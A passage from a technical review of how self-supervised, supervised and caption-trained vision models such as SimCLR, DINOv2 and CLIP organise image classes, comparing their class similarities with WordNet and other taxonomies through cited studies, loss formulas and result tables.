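| Pair | Chance of a step between them | SimCLR's loss, τ = 0.1 | HaoChen's loss, four dimensions | HaoChen's loss, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two huskies | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Husky, wolf | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Husky, fire engine | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With only two dimensions, the network can represent what all four classes share and the contrast between animals and vehicles, so it no longer distinguishes the husky from the wolf. In every column the husky is closer to the wolf than to the fire engine, but the similarities vary a lot. This is a good reason to compare models by how they rank the pairs rather than by the raw similarities.

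HaoChen and colleagues also prove that a simple classifier can recover the classes from the embeddings. Its error is at most on the order of α/ρ², where α measures how often a copy could belong to the wrong class and ρ measures how well connected each cluster is internally. The clusters can be narrower than the classes. For example, each breed can form a cluster within "dog".

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) study the relations between such clusters in *Beyond Separability*. Their example has two dog breeds, Brittanys and bulldogs, and two cat breeds, Persians and tabbies. They assume that links between breeds are rare, but several times more common between the two dog breeds than between a dog breed and a cat breed. They prove that, under this assumption, a classifier trained to tell Brittanys from Persians will also tell bulldogs from tabbies, even though it was given no labels for bulldogs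 or tabbies. The embeddings therefore contain the superclasses, dog and cat, as well as the breeds.

### Do copies of different photographs really overlap?

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, doubt that altered copies of different pictures overlap enough for this explanation to work. For each CIFAR-10 class, they altered the 5,000 training pictures as SimCLR does and trained a network to identify which picture each copy came from. Averaged over the ten classes, it was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, even on new copies. If copies of different pictures never coincide, the graph splits into a separate piece for each picture. They prove that the contrastive loss then has equally good solutions in which the classes are thoroughly mixed.

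HaoChen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their graph includes every photograph that could exist, and they accept that two pictures in an actual dataset almost never share an augmented copy. But a network trains only on the actual pictures, so it has to connect them itself by giving similar outputs to pictures that look similar.

The graph describes which relations the loss favours, but whether a network learns them also depends on its design. In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each picture as a unique tag. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used the tags to achieve a very low loss, but a classifier trained on their embeddings did little better than guessing. A ResNet did not use the tags and still separated the classes well, although its loss was much higher.

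### Images, classes and superclasses in a trained network

In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) tracked how these groups formed over 1,000 epochs of training on CIFAR-100. They mainly used VICReg, a self-supervised method that doesn't push individual pairs of images apart. Its loss has an invariance term, which brings partner copies together, and a regularisation term, which prevents collapse by requiring every output dimension to vary across the batch and penalising correlations between dimensions.

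To measure how tightly groups cluster, the researchers averaged each group's embeddings and assigned every training picture to the nearest average. Accuracy was close to 1.0 when each group was 100 altered copies of one photograph, and about 0.41 when the groups were the 100 classes, where guessing would give 0.01. Clustering by photograph improved mostly early in training and then levelled off, while clustering by class kept improving throughout.

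In the same test on the training pictures, a supervised network scored 1.0 on the classes, far above the self-supervised network. On new pictures, the self-supervised network did slightly better than a supervised network trained on unaltered pictures, so much of the gap on the training pictures came from the supervised network fitting their particular labels. Training the supervised network on altered copies considerably improved its result on new pictures.

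The regularisation term seems to cause much of the clustering by class. The invariance term barely improved during training, while the regularisation term fell as class accuracy rose. When Ben-Shaul and colleagues cut the weight on the variance part from 25 to 5, accuracy dropped sharply. Raising the weight to 100 didn't lower it, but partner copies ended up further apart.

Ben-Shaul and colleagues say it is unclear how this term produces semantic classes. The graph theory suggests an answer, because the loss in *Beyond Separability* has a similar form. That loss brings partner copies together and penalises dimensions that are correlated or don't vary. The penalty forces each dimension to represent a different pattern. The patterns that add least to the loss are those on which partner copies nearly always agree, and whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle is a good candidate for such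 a pattern.

With enough dimensions, a simple classifier might recover almost any division of the pictures into 100 groups. To check this, the researchers took labels from a separate ResNet-18 at different stages of its supervised training. Before training, it assigns labels that are consistent but arbitrary, and by the end they match the real classes. The closer the labels were to the real classes, the better a classifier could recover them from the VICReg embeddings, and this advantage grew as VICReg trained. The spread within each class changed about as much for real labels as for arbitrary ones, so the advantage grew because the class averages moved further apart.

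The evidence on superclasses is weaker. A classifier trained to name CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses became more accurate as training went on, and the deeper layers favoured superclasses over single classes. But such a classifier can learn to give one label to five classes that lie far apart, so its accuracy doesn't prove that classes in the same superclass, such as sharks and trout, are close together.

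### Classes that neither network had seen

In *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) tested the relations between classes more directly. They trained two ResNet-18s, one with SimCLR and one with labels, on the 50 classes in ten of CIFAR-100's superclasses, then tested both on the 50 classes in the other ten. Neither network had learned from labels or pictures of the tested classes, so the training labels could affect the result only through the general features the supervised network had learned.

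One test compares each pair of new classes by averaging the embeddings of ten pictures from each class and assigning further pictures to the nearer average. A higher error rate means the two classes are closer. SimCLR's embeddings gave an average accuracy of about 89 percent in an early convolutional layer and 86 percent in a much deeper one, where the supervised network reached about 90 percent.

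The researchers then used hierarchical clustering on the error rates, cut the resulting tree into ten groups, and compared these with the ten superclasses. At their best layers, the two networks matched the superclasses about equally well. When SimCLR's groups mixed superclasses, they rarely combined natural things with artifacts. Unlike the supervised network, SimCLR also formed a clear group of reptiles.

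SimCLR's match was best in the early layer and weakened towards the output, while the supervised network's improved with depth. Early layers mostly respond to simple features such as colours, edges and textures, which may be enough to group many of CIFAR-100's small pictures. The comparison didn't include an untrained network as a baseline, so we don't know how much of the match either kind of training produced.

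### Self-distillation and masked reconstruction

Some self-supervised models learn without comparing one photograph with another. In self-distillation, the method behind DINO, a student network and a teacher network each receive a different copy of the same picture. Each network turns its copy into probabilities over thousands of outputs that have no assigned meaning, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Other adjustments keep the teacher from producing the same probabilities for every picture.

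These outputs work like classes that form during training. The teacher can divide its probability between several of them, which conveys to the student that a picture resembles more than one group, as the large network's probabilities did in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s. DINOv2 adds a task involving hidden parts of the picture. DINOv3, from 2025, is a larger model with an extra step that preserves the relations between patches of the same image.

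Masked autoencoders (MAE) hide most of a picture's patches and learn to fill in the missing pixels. The training loss never compares two photographs and doesn't require two copies of one photograph to have similar embeddings. MAE may still learn a lot about huskies and wolves that a later classifier could use. But its training gives no particular meaning to the cosine similarity between two embeddings, so a poor match with WordNet could be due to the use of cosine similarity as well as to the model.

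For DINOv2, there is direct evidence of taxonomic groups. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 40 layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 12,288. Its loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

where x is the embedding, x̂ is the reconstruction and z_i is the strength of feature i. The second term penalises active features, so that each picture uses only a few.

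The autoencoders learned from ImageNet images without their labels. The researchers then identified the classes that activated each feature and found the narrowest WordNet category containing all those classes. A feature's coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate it. For example, 7 of ImageNet's 59 bird classes activated one feature in layer 24, giving it a coverage of 0.119.

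That feature was an exception in its layer, where most features responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 features each covered an entire WordNet category with at least two classes. The categories included sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, warships and whales. (The paper's discussion says that early layers match the hierarchy better, but its measurements show the opposite.)

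Ninety features are less than 1 percent of the total, and some of the categories are tiny. ImageNet has only two whales, the grey whale and the killer whale. The measure is strict, though. If a whale feature also responded to one kind of ship, the narrowest category containing both would be very broad, and the coverage would fall almost to zero. Olson and colleagues studied only DINOv2, so we can't tell from their results whether it has more of these features than a supervised classifier or an untrained network.

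### Where the groups depart from kinds

Pictures from different classes can look more alike than pictures from the same class. Zhang, Lu and Xuan (2023), in *How does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive method based on SimCLR and looked for the most similar pair of pictures with different labels. For a ResNet-18, the pair was a bird and an aeroplane, both dark shapes against a blue sky. A supervised ResNet-18 separated them. The contrastive network also placed some pictures of the same class far apart because they differed in colour, shape or viewpoint.

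Such cases are uncommon among the very nearest neighbours but become more frequent further out. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of each picture's neighbours belonged to its own class:

| Neighbours counted | Contrastive ResNet-18 | Supervised ResNet-18 | Contrastive transformer | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| 100 | 85% | 97% | 80% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 97% | 53% | 99% |

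We would expect this if a contrastive model links the pictures in a class through chains of similar ones. Neighbours along a chain usually share a class, but the pictures at its two ends may be further from each other than from pictures of something else. The class centroid then averages over quite different regions, such as birds in the sky and birds on the ground, and may describe neither well. Comparing centroids can therefore miss part of how a contrastive model groups its pictures.

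Colour would play a larger role if SimCLR weren't designed to suppress it. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph usually have such similar colours that a colour histogram is enough to match them. A network trained with cropping alone could therefore match crops by colour and learn little about shape. When they increased the colour distortion from an eighth of its usual strength to the full amount, the accuracy of a classifier trained on SimCLR's embeddings rose from 59.6 to 63.2 percent. The accuracy of a supervised network trained with the same distortions fell from 77.0 to 75.7 percent.

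A supervised network can use its labels to learn when colour is useful, such as for telling a lemon from an orange. In SimCLR, researchers decide in advance whether colour should matter when they choose how to alter the training images, so people still influence which images the model treats as similar, even without labels. Removing colour made GoogLeNet confuse food with tableware and fungi, so a model trained to ignore colour might also group its food classes together less well.

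Cropping can create relations between classes that appear in the same photograph. In the usual settings, a crop may cover as little as 8 percent of the picture, so one crop of a photograph of a dog team may show a husky and another the sled. The loss pulls the representations of the two crops together, and every such photograph adds a link between huskies and sleds in the augmentation graph. A model could therefore learn this thematic relation from images alone, without any caption that mentions both, though none of these experiments measured how strong the effect is.

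Embeddings can also reflect a picture's medium. In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with photos and sketches of dogs and cats. A classifier trained to tell dogs from cats in photos also worked on sketches, and one trained to tell dog photos from dog sketches also worked on cats. The embeddings therefore captured the medium as well as the kind of animal.

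## What can captions teach an image encoder about how classes relate?

SimCLR learns to match two crops of the same photograph, whereas CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, so the words people choose help determine which pictures end up close together. A caption about the snow connects a photo of a husky with different pictures than a caption about the breed would.

### CLIP's loss

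Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector x and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector y. Both vectors have length 1, so their product x · y is their cosine similarity. For a batch of N pictures with their captions, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i { log [ exp(x_i · y_i/τ) / Σ_k exp(x_i · y_k/τ) ] + log [ exp(x_i · y_i/τ) / Σ_k exp(x_k · y_i/τ) ] }

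The first logarithm is the cross-entropy for picking picture i's caption out of all the captions in the batch, and the second is for picking caption i's picture out of all the pictures. The captions serve as the templates in a classifier, except that a network computes each template from the caption's words. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs from a collection of 400 million. They let the temperature τ change during training but kept it at or above 0.01. They altered the pictures only by cropping, so CLIP's training did less than SimCLR's to make the model ignore colour.

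Both of CLIP's encoders started from random weights, so everything the text encoder learned about the words "husky" and "wolf" came from these captions and pictures. WordNet had a small influence on which pairs were collected, but the training didn't use its tree. The researchers searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries. These were mostly frequent words and article titles from Wikipedia, but they also included every WordNet synset that wasn't already on the list.

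Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, build on an earlier result about where this loss is lowest:

x · y/τ = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + constant

Here p(y | x) is the probability that picture x has caption y, and p(y) is how common the caption is overall. The formula divides by p(y) because the wrong answers in a batch are captions from other pictures. A generic caption often appears among them, so fitting a particular picture should add little to its score. The formula corresponds to the ratio for two crops in image-only training. Real encoders only approximate it, because training may settle on a worse solution and because the product of two vectors can't reproduce every table of values.

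### How shared captions relate classes

Suppose a collection contains 100 photos each of huskies, wolves and sleds, and people use only five captions. This invented table shows how often they use each caption and the resulting ratio p(y | x)/p(y).

| Caption | Husky photos | Wolf photos | Sled photos | Ratio for husky | Ratio for wolf | Ratio for sled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky" | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
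| "A wolf" | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "A sled" | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "A furry animal" | 40 | 40 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "A sled ride" | 20 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

"A furry animal" accompanies 40 percent of the husky photos but only 27 percent of all photos, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio for wolf photos is the same, so both classes should be fairly close to this caption's vector, which draws them towards each other. This relation is taxonomic because the caption names a kind of thing. "A sled ride" names an event and draws the huskies towards the sleds, which is a thematic relation. If a caption never accompanies a class, the ratio is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the loss keeps pushing the caption and that class's photos apart.

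Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, make this argument precise for a variant of CLIP's loss, modelled on the one by HaoChen and colleagues. They prove that training on pictures and captions gives the same optimal image vectors, up to rotation and scaling, as training on images alone with a different choice of partners. Instead of two crops of one photo, the partners are two photos that share a caption. Compared with chance, photos from classes a and b become partners at a rate of

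Σ_c p(c | a) p(c | b) / p(c)

where c runs over the captions. For the husky and the wolf this is 0.4 × 0.4/0.267 = 0.6, for the husky and the sled it is 0.2 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.4, and for the wolf and the sled it is 0. Now suppose that people had written "a sled ride" instead of "a furry animal" under 20 of the husky photos. The husky would then score 0.4 with the wolf and 0.6 with the sled, so its closest class would change although every photograph stayed the same.

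With one-hot labels, no two classes share a caption, so all three pairs score 0 and the model can learn how the classes relate only from the pictures. CLIP can learn this from both the captions and the pictures, since its image encoder also tends to give similar vectors to pictures that look alike.

Real captions rarely match word for word, so the text encoder has to connect "a husky asleep on the porch" with "a wolf asleep at the zoo" through the words they share, much as an image-only model has to connect crops that are never quite the same. People also leave out what seems obvious. Few would write "mammal" under a photo of a wolf, so the taxonomic overlap between captions probably comes from everyday words such as "dog" and from things people say about many animals, such as that they have fur or are asleep.

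Zhang, Wang and Wang compared the two sources of partners, captions and crops, on real data. They trained one vision transformer with CLIP's method and another with SimCLR's, both on the same 15 million captioned Flickr photos. They then used 1,000 ImageNet pictures from ten classes to estimate how often partners would belong to different classes. The estimate was 0.60 for partners that share a caption and 0.85 for partners from crops. Random pairing would give about 0.9. They inferred the estimates from the models' similarities because the true probabilities are unknown.

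They also trained SimCLR on ImageNet with extra pairs, each made of a picture and its nearest neighbour according to CLIP. A simple classifier's accuracy on the resulting embeddings rose from 61.2 to 67.4 percent. However, the CLIP model was OpenAI's, which had been trained on 400 million pictures, so the improvement may not be due to the captions alone.

### Why the two encoders can have different trees

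CLIP's loss never compares two pictures or two captions. It depends only on products between a picture and a caption, as *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) notes. The two encoders can therefore match pictures with captions perfectly and still relate the classes differently. Here is an invented example in two dimensions, where each vector is a direction:

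| | Direction of the image | Direction of the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0° | 10° |
| Wolf | 40° | 30° |
| Sled | −30° | −50° |

Each image is closest to its own caption, and each caption to its own image. With τ at 0.01, the model would give every correct match a probability above 99.99 percent. The husky's caption is 20° from the wolf's and 60° from the sled's, but its image is 40° from the wolf's and 30° from the sled's. A dendrogram would therefore join the husky with the wolf if built from the captions, but with the sled if built from the images.

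Zhang, Wang and Wang found that their variant of the loss constrains the vectors even less. One can stretch a dimension of the image vectors and shrink the same dimension of the text vectors without changing the loss. CLIP's vectors all have length 1, which restricts such stretching.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice that CLIP's loss doesn't compare images with each other. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes CLIP's image similarities unreliable. For example, a photo of a cat may lie closer to a photo of a dog than to another cat. They converted each image into an artificial word and ran it through the text encoder. This retrieved similar images better than comparing the image embeddings directly. The conversion didn't help with SLIP, which adds SimCLR's loss to CLIP's, so they concluded that comparing images during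 training reduces the problem.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that the similarities between images aren't arbitrary. If we know an image's similarity to enough captions whose vectors point in independent directions, we can solve linear equations for the image's position. In two dimensions, two captions are enough. Once the captions' positions are fixed, their similarities to the images therefore determine how similar the images are to one another. This is consistent with the husky example, because the captions can determine the images' positions without the images forming the same pattern as the captions.

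Herzog and Wang also tested the claim that CLIP's image similarities are unusually poor. On an easy collection of cat and dog photos, they used one picture to search for others of the same animal. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100 for how high the right pictures ranked, ahead of DINOv2 (81.8) and DINOv3 (84.3), which had trained on images alone. When the researchers searched with text instead, CLIP scored 99.3. They attribute the difference to images being more ambiguous than words, since a photo of a cat on a sofa could be a request for cats or for sofas.

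To check this, they kept only the directions in the image embeddings along which the text embeddings of ImageNet's class names vary most. The average retrieval score over 13 datasets rose from 41.6 to 49.0 for a small CLIP model. SLIP, which had compared images during training, also improved, from 35.6 to 39.4. But this step made CLIP slightly worse at finding street scenes with the same weather or time of day.

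CLIP's image embeddings therefore encode more than the class, including the background and lighting. Averaging the embeddings of a class's images into a centroid removes some of this, but not what most of the images share, such as the snow in photos of huskies. An embedding of the word "husky" isn't computed from a particular set of photos, so we might expect text embeddings to give a cleaner taxonomy.

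### Trees from text and trees from pictures

In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine versions of CLIP and four models with similar training, including two versions of Google's SigLIP. For each class in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CUB (a dataset of 200 bird species), they computed one average embedding from training pictures and another from written descriptions. They then built trees by hierarchical clustering with average similarities. In one example, the tree built from SigLIP's image embeddings of CIFAR-10 classes joined birds with deer.

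They compared the trees with three ontologies, which are large catalogues of kinds: SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. For each group in a tree, they found the narrowest category in the ontology that contains all its classes. They then scored every link between a group and one of its parts. If the part's own category is δ steps below the group's, the link scores

min(1, 2/δ)

and it scores 0 if there is no route down. The average over all links is the tree's hierarchical consistency. WordNet can illustrate the scoring. A group of huskies and wolves corresponds to "canine", one step above "wolf", so the link to the wolf scores 1. If the wolf were grouped with a fire engine, the narrowest shared category would be "whole", ten steps above "wolf", and the link would score 0.2.

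Across the three ontologies and the three general datasets, trees from text were more consistent than trees from pictures by an average of 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.032. Centroids from pictures were better for classification. When the researchers assigned test pictures to the nearest centroid, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher with centroids from pictures than with centroids from text. The averages hide large differences between the datasets:

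| Dataset | Accuracy, picture centroids | Accuracy, text centroids | Consistency with Yago, pictures | Consistency with Yago, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 83% | 0.708 | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66% | 56% | 0.713 | 0.757 |
| ImageNet | 68.5% | 62.7% | 0.775 | 0.795 |
| CUB (birds) | 75.4% | 4.4% | 0.871 | 0.824 |

The bird dataset accounts for most of the gap in accuracy, which is only 5 to 10 points on the other datasets. It also reverses the result for consistency, at least with Yago and OpenCyc. The advantage of text is clearest on CIFAR-100.

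Even this advantage may not come from what the text encoder learned. For the general datasets, the descriptions included each class's synonyms and its definition from WordNet. Definitions usually name the broader kind, as in "a breed of dog", so the text encoder received part of the taxonomy in its input. A comparison using class names alone would better test what the encoder learned.

Schwalbe and colleagues also compared each model's text and picture trees directly. They counted the insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one tree into the other, scaled so that 0 means the trees are identical and 1 means rebuilding the tree from nothing. The averages for the 13 models ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, while two random trees over 1,000 classes score about 0.54. By this measure, the text and picture trees of a single model are no more alike than random trees. The measure is strict, though,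 because two trees that join three breeds of dog in different orders count as different even if both keep dogs apart from vehicles.

The trees are also a rough summary of the embeddings when there are many classes. The researchers classified pictures by starting at the top of a tree and choosing the closer branch at each fork. Averaged over models and kinds of centroid, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82 percent, close to the 87 percent from comparing each picture with every class directly. On ImageNet it was 18 percent instead of 67.5, so a tree of ImageNet's 1,000 classes omits much of what the model uses to tell them apart.

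### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that telling classes apart trades off against relating them as people do. Across 156 combinations of model, dataset and centroid type, accuracy correlated negatively with consistency (−0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for Yago and −0.22 for OpenCyc).

But these correlations pool the datasets. All of CUB's classes are birds, so even a poor tree stays within one small part of the ontology and scores well on consistency, while the text centroids for CUB have by far the lowest accuracy. CIFAR-10 has the highest accuracy and low consistency. These differences can produce a negative correlation even if no model faces a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Comparing models shows little sign of one. The larger-input version of SigLIP was the most accurate of the 13, averaging 80 percent, and also had the highest consistency with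 SUMO and Yago.

The researchers also trained a small network to rearrange CIFAR-10 embeddings so that the picture tree would follow the text tree. For the one CLIP model they tested, accuracy with picture centroids fell from 95.8 to 87.1 percent. When the target was the original tree with two classes swapped at random, accuracy fell to 85.8 percent. The rearranging itself therefore seems to reduce accuracy, whether or not the new tree makes more sense.

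### General and specific captions

A taxonomy places huskies near wolves and groups both under "animal". Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, looked for this order from general to specific in CLIP's text embeddings. They built HierarCaps, a dataset in which each picture has four captions of increasing detail, such as "animal", "goat", "goat on island" and "a goat eating leaves of a lemon tree on the island". Language models wrote the shorter captions from a real one, and the researchers corrected 1,000 series by hand for testing.

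They took the embedding r of an empty caption as the root of the hierarchy and measured each caption's distance from it, ‖y − r‖. CLIP's optimum suggests why this might work. An empty caption could accompany any picture, so its ratio p(y | x)/p(y) would be about 1 for all of them. "Animal" has a moderately high ratio for many pictures, and the long caption about the goat has a very high ratio for a few. A general caption has to be reasonably close to many pictures, so we expect it to lie somewhere in the middle.

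The researchers scored each series with Kendall's correlation. Four captions make six pairs, and the score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. The base-size CLIP averaged 0.89, which means about one pair in 18 was in the wrong order. A much larger open version of CLIP averaged 0.83.

In this result, the distance from an empty caption may reflect length as well as meaning, because the most specific caption in each series had to be at least two words longer than the one before it. A test with word pairs avoids much of this problem. Alper and Averbuch-Elor took human ratings from HyperLex of the degree to which one word is a kind of another, and compared them with an angle between the words' embeddings, as seen from the root. The correlation was 0.44 for the base-size CLIP but only 0.06 for the large open version, so the text encoders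 don't all represent kinds equally well.

The order scores use only text embeddings, so they don't measure how CLIP relates pictures. Even among the captions, "animal" being closer to the root than "goat" doesn't show that "goat" is closer to "sheep" than to "lorry".

In a further experiment, Alper and Averbuch-Elor trained the text encoder on more of these series while keeping the image encoder fixed. The order score of the base-size CLIP rose from 0.89 to 0.99, while its accuracy at matching CIFAR-100 pictures with class names fell only from 66 to 65 percent. The text hierarchy improved without any change in the relations between classes in the image encoder.

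### What captions bring together in the image encoder

Sparse autoencoders, which Olson and colleagues used on DINOv2, give more direct evidence about the image encoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained one on CLIP's image encoder and another on DINOv2. One of CLIP's features responded to accidents, whether shown in a photo of a car crash, a photo of a crashed plane or a cartoon of a collision. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to all of these.

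Another CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps.

A flag and a pavement don't look alike and aren't the same kind of thing, but captions for both may mention Brazil. If shared captions draw pictures together, we would expect a model to relate the two, and the relation would be thematic rather than taxonomic. Stevens and colleagues found these features by looking through examples, so we don't know how common they are. DINOv2 might also represent accidents with several features instead of one. The two models also learned from different pictures, which could contribute to the contrast between them as well as the captions.

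Shared captions don't always have this effect. A photo of a dog and the word "dog" written on a sign could both have captions that mention a dog, but Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Language-Biased Image Classification* that CLIP's image encoder had learned to read words without representing them in the same way as the things they name. They tested this by printing 150 different words on each of 274 pictures. When both the printed words and the possible answers were everyday names such as "dog", the word changed CLIP's answer 74 percent of the time. But words related in meaning to the picture were no more likely to change the answer than unrelated ones.

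## Which kind of model comes closest to WordNet, and can the measures tell?

Supervised classifiers, self-supervised models and CLIP all relate their classes in ways that resemble WordNet. Two studies scored all three kinds on the same 100 classes of mini-ImageNet but ranked them differently. Filus and Żarski put DINOv2 slightly ahead of CLIP and of every supervised network they tested, while Filus and colleagues put CLIP ahead of DINOv2. The differences are small in both studies, and several of the measures used in such comparisons give high scores for reasons other than a resemblance to WordNet.

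### Agreement over the whole table

Filus and Żarski use a score they call the Similarity Alignment Index. They remove the diagonal from the model's class similarity matrix A and from the matrix B of WordNet path similarities, rescale the other entries of each to run from 0 to 1, and take the cosine between the two:

SAI = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² × Σ B_ij²)

DINOv2 scored 0.85 and CLIP 0.82. The supervised networks all scored above 0.80, and the best reached about 0.84.

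The invented model of the husky, wolf, sled and fire engine would score 0.88 on the index. If we reverse its ranking, so that the most similar pair becomes the least similar, Spearman's correlation with WordNet falls from 0.94 to −0.94, but the index only falls to 0.19. The index can't go below zero because the rescaled tables contain no negative numbers.

CLIP's table had more similarities between animals and artifacts than DINOv2's. Filus and Żarski attribute this to language, since captions often mention a dog together with things found in a home. Their explanation fits the theory that shared captions draw classes together, but they didn't test it. Dogs also appear in photographs of living rooms, so the pictures alone could create the same links.

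The supervised networks' tables came from templates, but those for DINOv2 and CLIP came from averaged image features. To see how much this matters, Filus and Żarski made both kinds of table for one supervised network, MobileNetV2, and the two agreed at 0.92 to 0.95. If one table scores 0.82 against WordNet, a second table that agrees with it at 0.93 could in principle score anything from 0.55 to 0.97. The extremes are unlikely, but the models being compared differ by only 0.03, so the change of method could easily account for the gap between DINOv2 and the best supervised network.

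The training data differed too. The supervised networks learned from mini-ImageNet's 50,000 training pictures, while CLIP learned from 400 million and DINOv2 from a collection that was also far larger than mini-ImageNet. A supervised classifier trained on that much data might have scored higher than either CLIP or DINOv2.

DINOv2's match with WordNet probably doesn't come from reading signs and labels in its training pictures. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) tested whether a model represents a picture of a printed word, such as "husky", in the same way as photographs of what the word names. For three sizes of DINOv2, the cosine similarity between matching words and classes was practically zero, compared with 0.24 for CLIP. The larger versions of its successor, DINOv3, did connect words with classes, one of them about as strongly as CLIP, so the same can't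 be assumed of DINOv3.

### Agreement among the closest classes

Filus and colleagues look only at a model's strongest links. They start with the most similar pair of classes, then add the next most similar pair, and so on, skipping any two classes that earlier links already connect. The result is called a maximum spanning tree. For 100 classes it has 99 links, out of 4,950 possible pairs. The model's semantic depth is the average depth in WordNet of the lowest common ancestor of each linked pair:

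SD = (1/|T|) Σ depth(LCA(i, j)), summed over the links (i, j) in the tree T

In the four-class example, the invented model's tree links husky with wolf, husky with sled, and sled with fire engine. The common ancestors of these pairs are "canine" (depth 13), "whole" (4) and "vehicle" (8), which gives an average semantic depth of 8.33. WordNet's own path similarities produce the same three links and so the same score, even though the model wrongly treats the sled as more similar to the husky than to the fire engine.

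On mini-ImageNet, the eight supervised networks had semantic depths from 7.08 to 7.64. DINOv2 reached 7.68 and CLIP 7.82, compared with 8.52 for WordNet's path similarities. Filus and colleagues expected a high score from CLIP, which learned from text, but were surprised by DINOv2's high score.

They also repeated the measurement after dividing the classes into groups, with a separate tree for each group. This removes some of the weak links that a single tree needs to hold everything together. The order of the models depended on how they formed the groups:

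| Grouping method | DINOv2 | CLIP | Best supervised network | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.68 | 7.82 | 7.64 | 8.52 |
| Louvain | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.70 | 8.96 |
| OPTICS | 7.55 | 7.58 | 7.64 | 8.48 |
| Affinity propagation | 7.60 | 7.87 | 7.68 | 8.90 |
| HDBSCAN | 7.68 | 7.62 | 7.44 | 8.39 |

CLIP comes closest to WordNet with three of the methods, a supervised transformer with one and DINOv2 with one. Without grouping, CLIP leads DINOv2 by an average of 0.14 levels of depth per link, or about 14 levels in total over 99 links. A link between two breeds of dog has a depth of at least 14, while a link between a dog and a household object has a depth of 4, so one or two links could account for the whole difference. The supervised networks differ from one another by four times as much as CLIP and DINOv2 do.

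Semantic depth also depends on how finely WordNet divides each category. A link between two trucks can't score as high as one between two retrievers, because WordNet has fewer levels for trucks. When a word has two parents, its depth can also depend on the path. "Dog" is at depth 14 through "canine" but 9 through "domestic animal". To handle such cases, Malashin and colleagues simplified WordNet to a tree in some experiments and kept the full graph in others.

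The two results for CLIP don't necessarily conflict. A dog's closest neighbour in CLIP may be another dog, which is good for semantic depth, while many dogs may also be moderately similar to sofas, which lowers the score over the whole table. Comparisons with human judgement show a similar split between fine and broad relations.

### How serious the mistakes are

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, used WordNet to grade the mistakes of 75 models on ImageNet. Of the models, 36 were trained on ImageNet labels, the other 39, mostly versions of CLIP, were trained on images with text, and none was purely self-supervised.

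If the correct class is y and the model answers y′, the severity of the mistake is

D(y′, y) = I(y) − I(LCA(y, y′))

where I(c) = −log₂ p(c) and p(c) is the share of ImageNet's classes that belong to category c. A single class has a share of 1/1000 and a category with n classes has a share of n/1000, so the formula simplifies to log₂ n. Mistaking one of ImageNet's two whales for the other scores 1. Two birds whose narrowest common category is "bird" score 5.9, because ImageNet has 59 bird classes. Two dogs that share only the category "dog" score more than 6.6, because there are over a hundred breeds. The measure therefore counts confusing a husky with a chihuahua as worse than confusing an ostrich with a hummingbird.

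The table gives the average severity of four models' mistakes. The last column multiplies that average by the share of pictures the model got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average severity of mistakes | Severity per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, labels | 69.8% | 6.64 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 73.3% | 6.54 | 1.75 |
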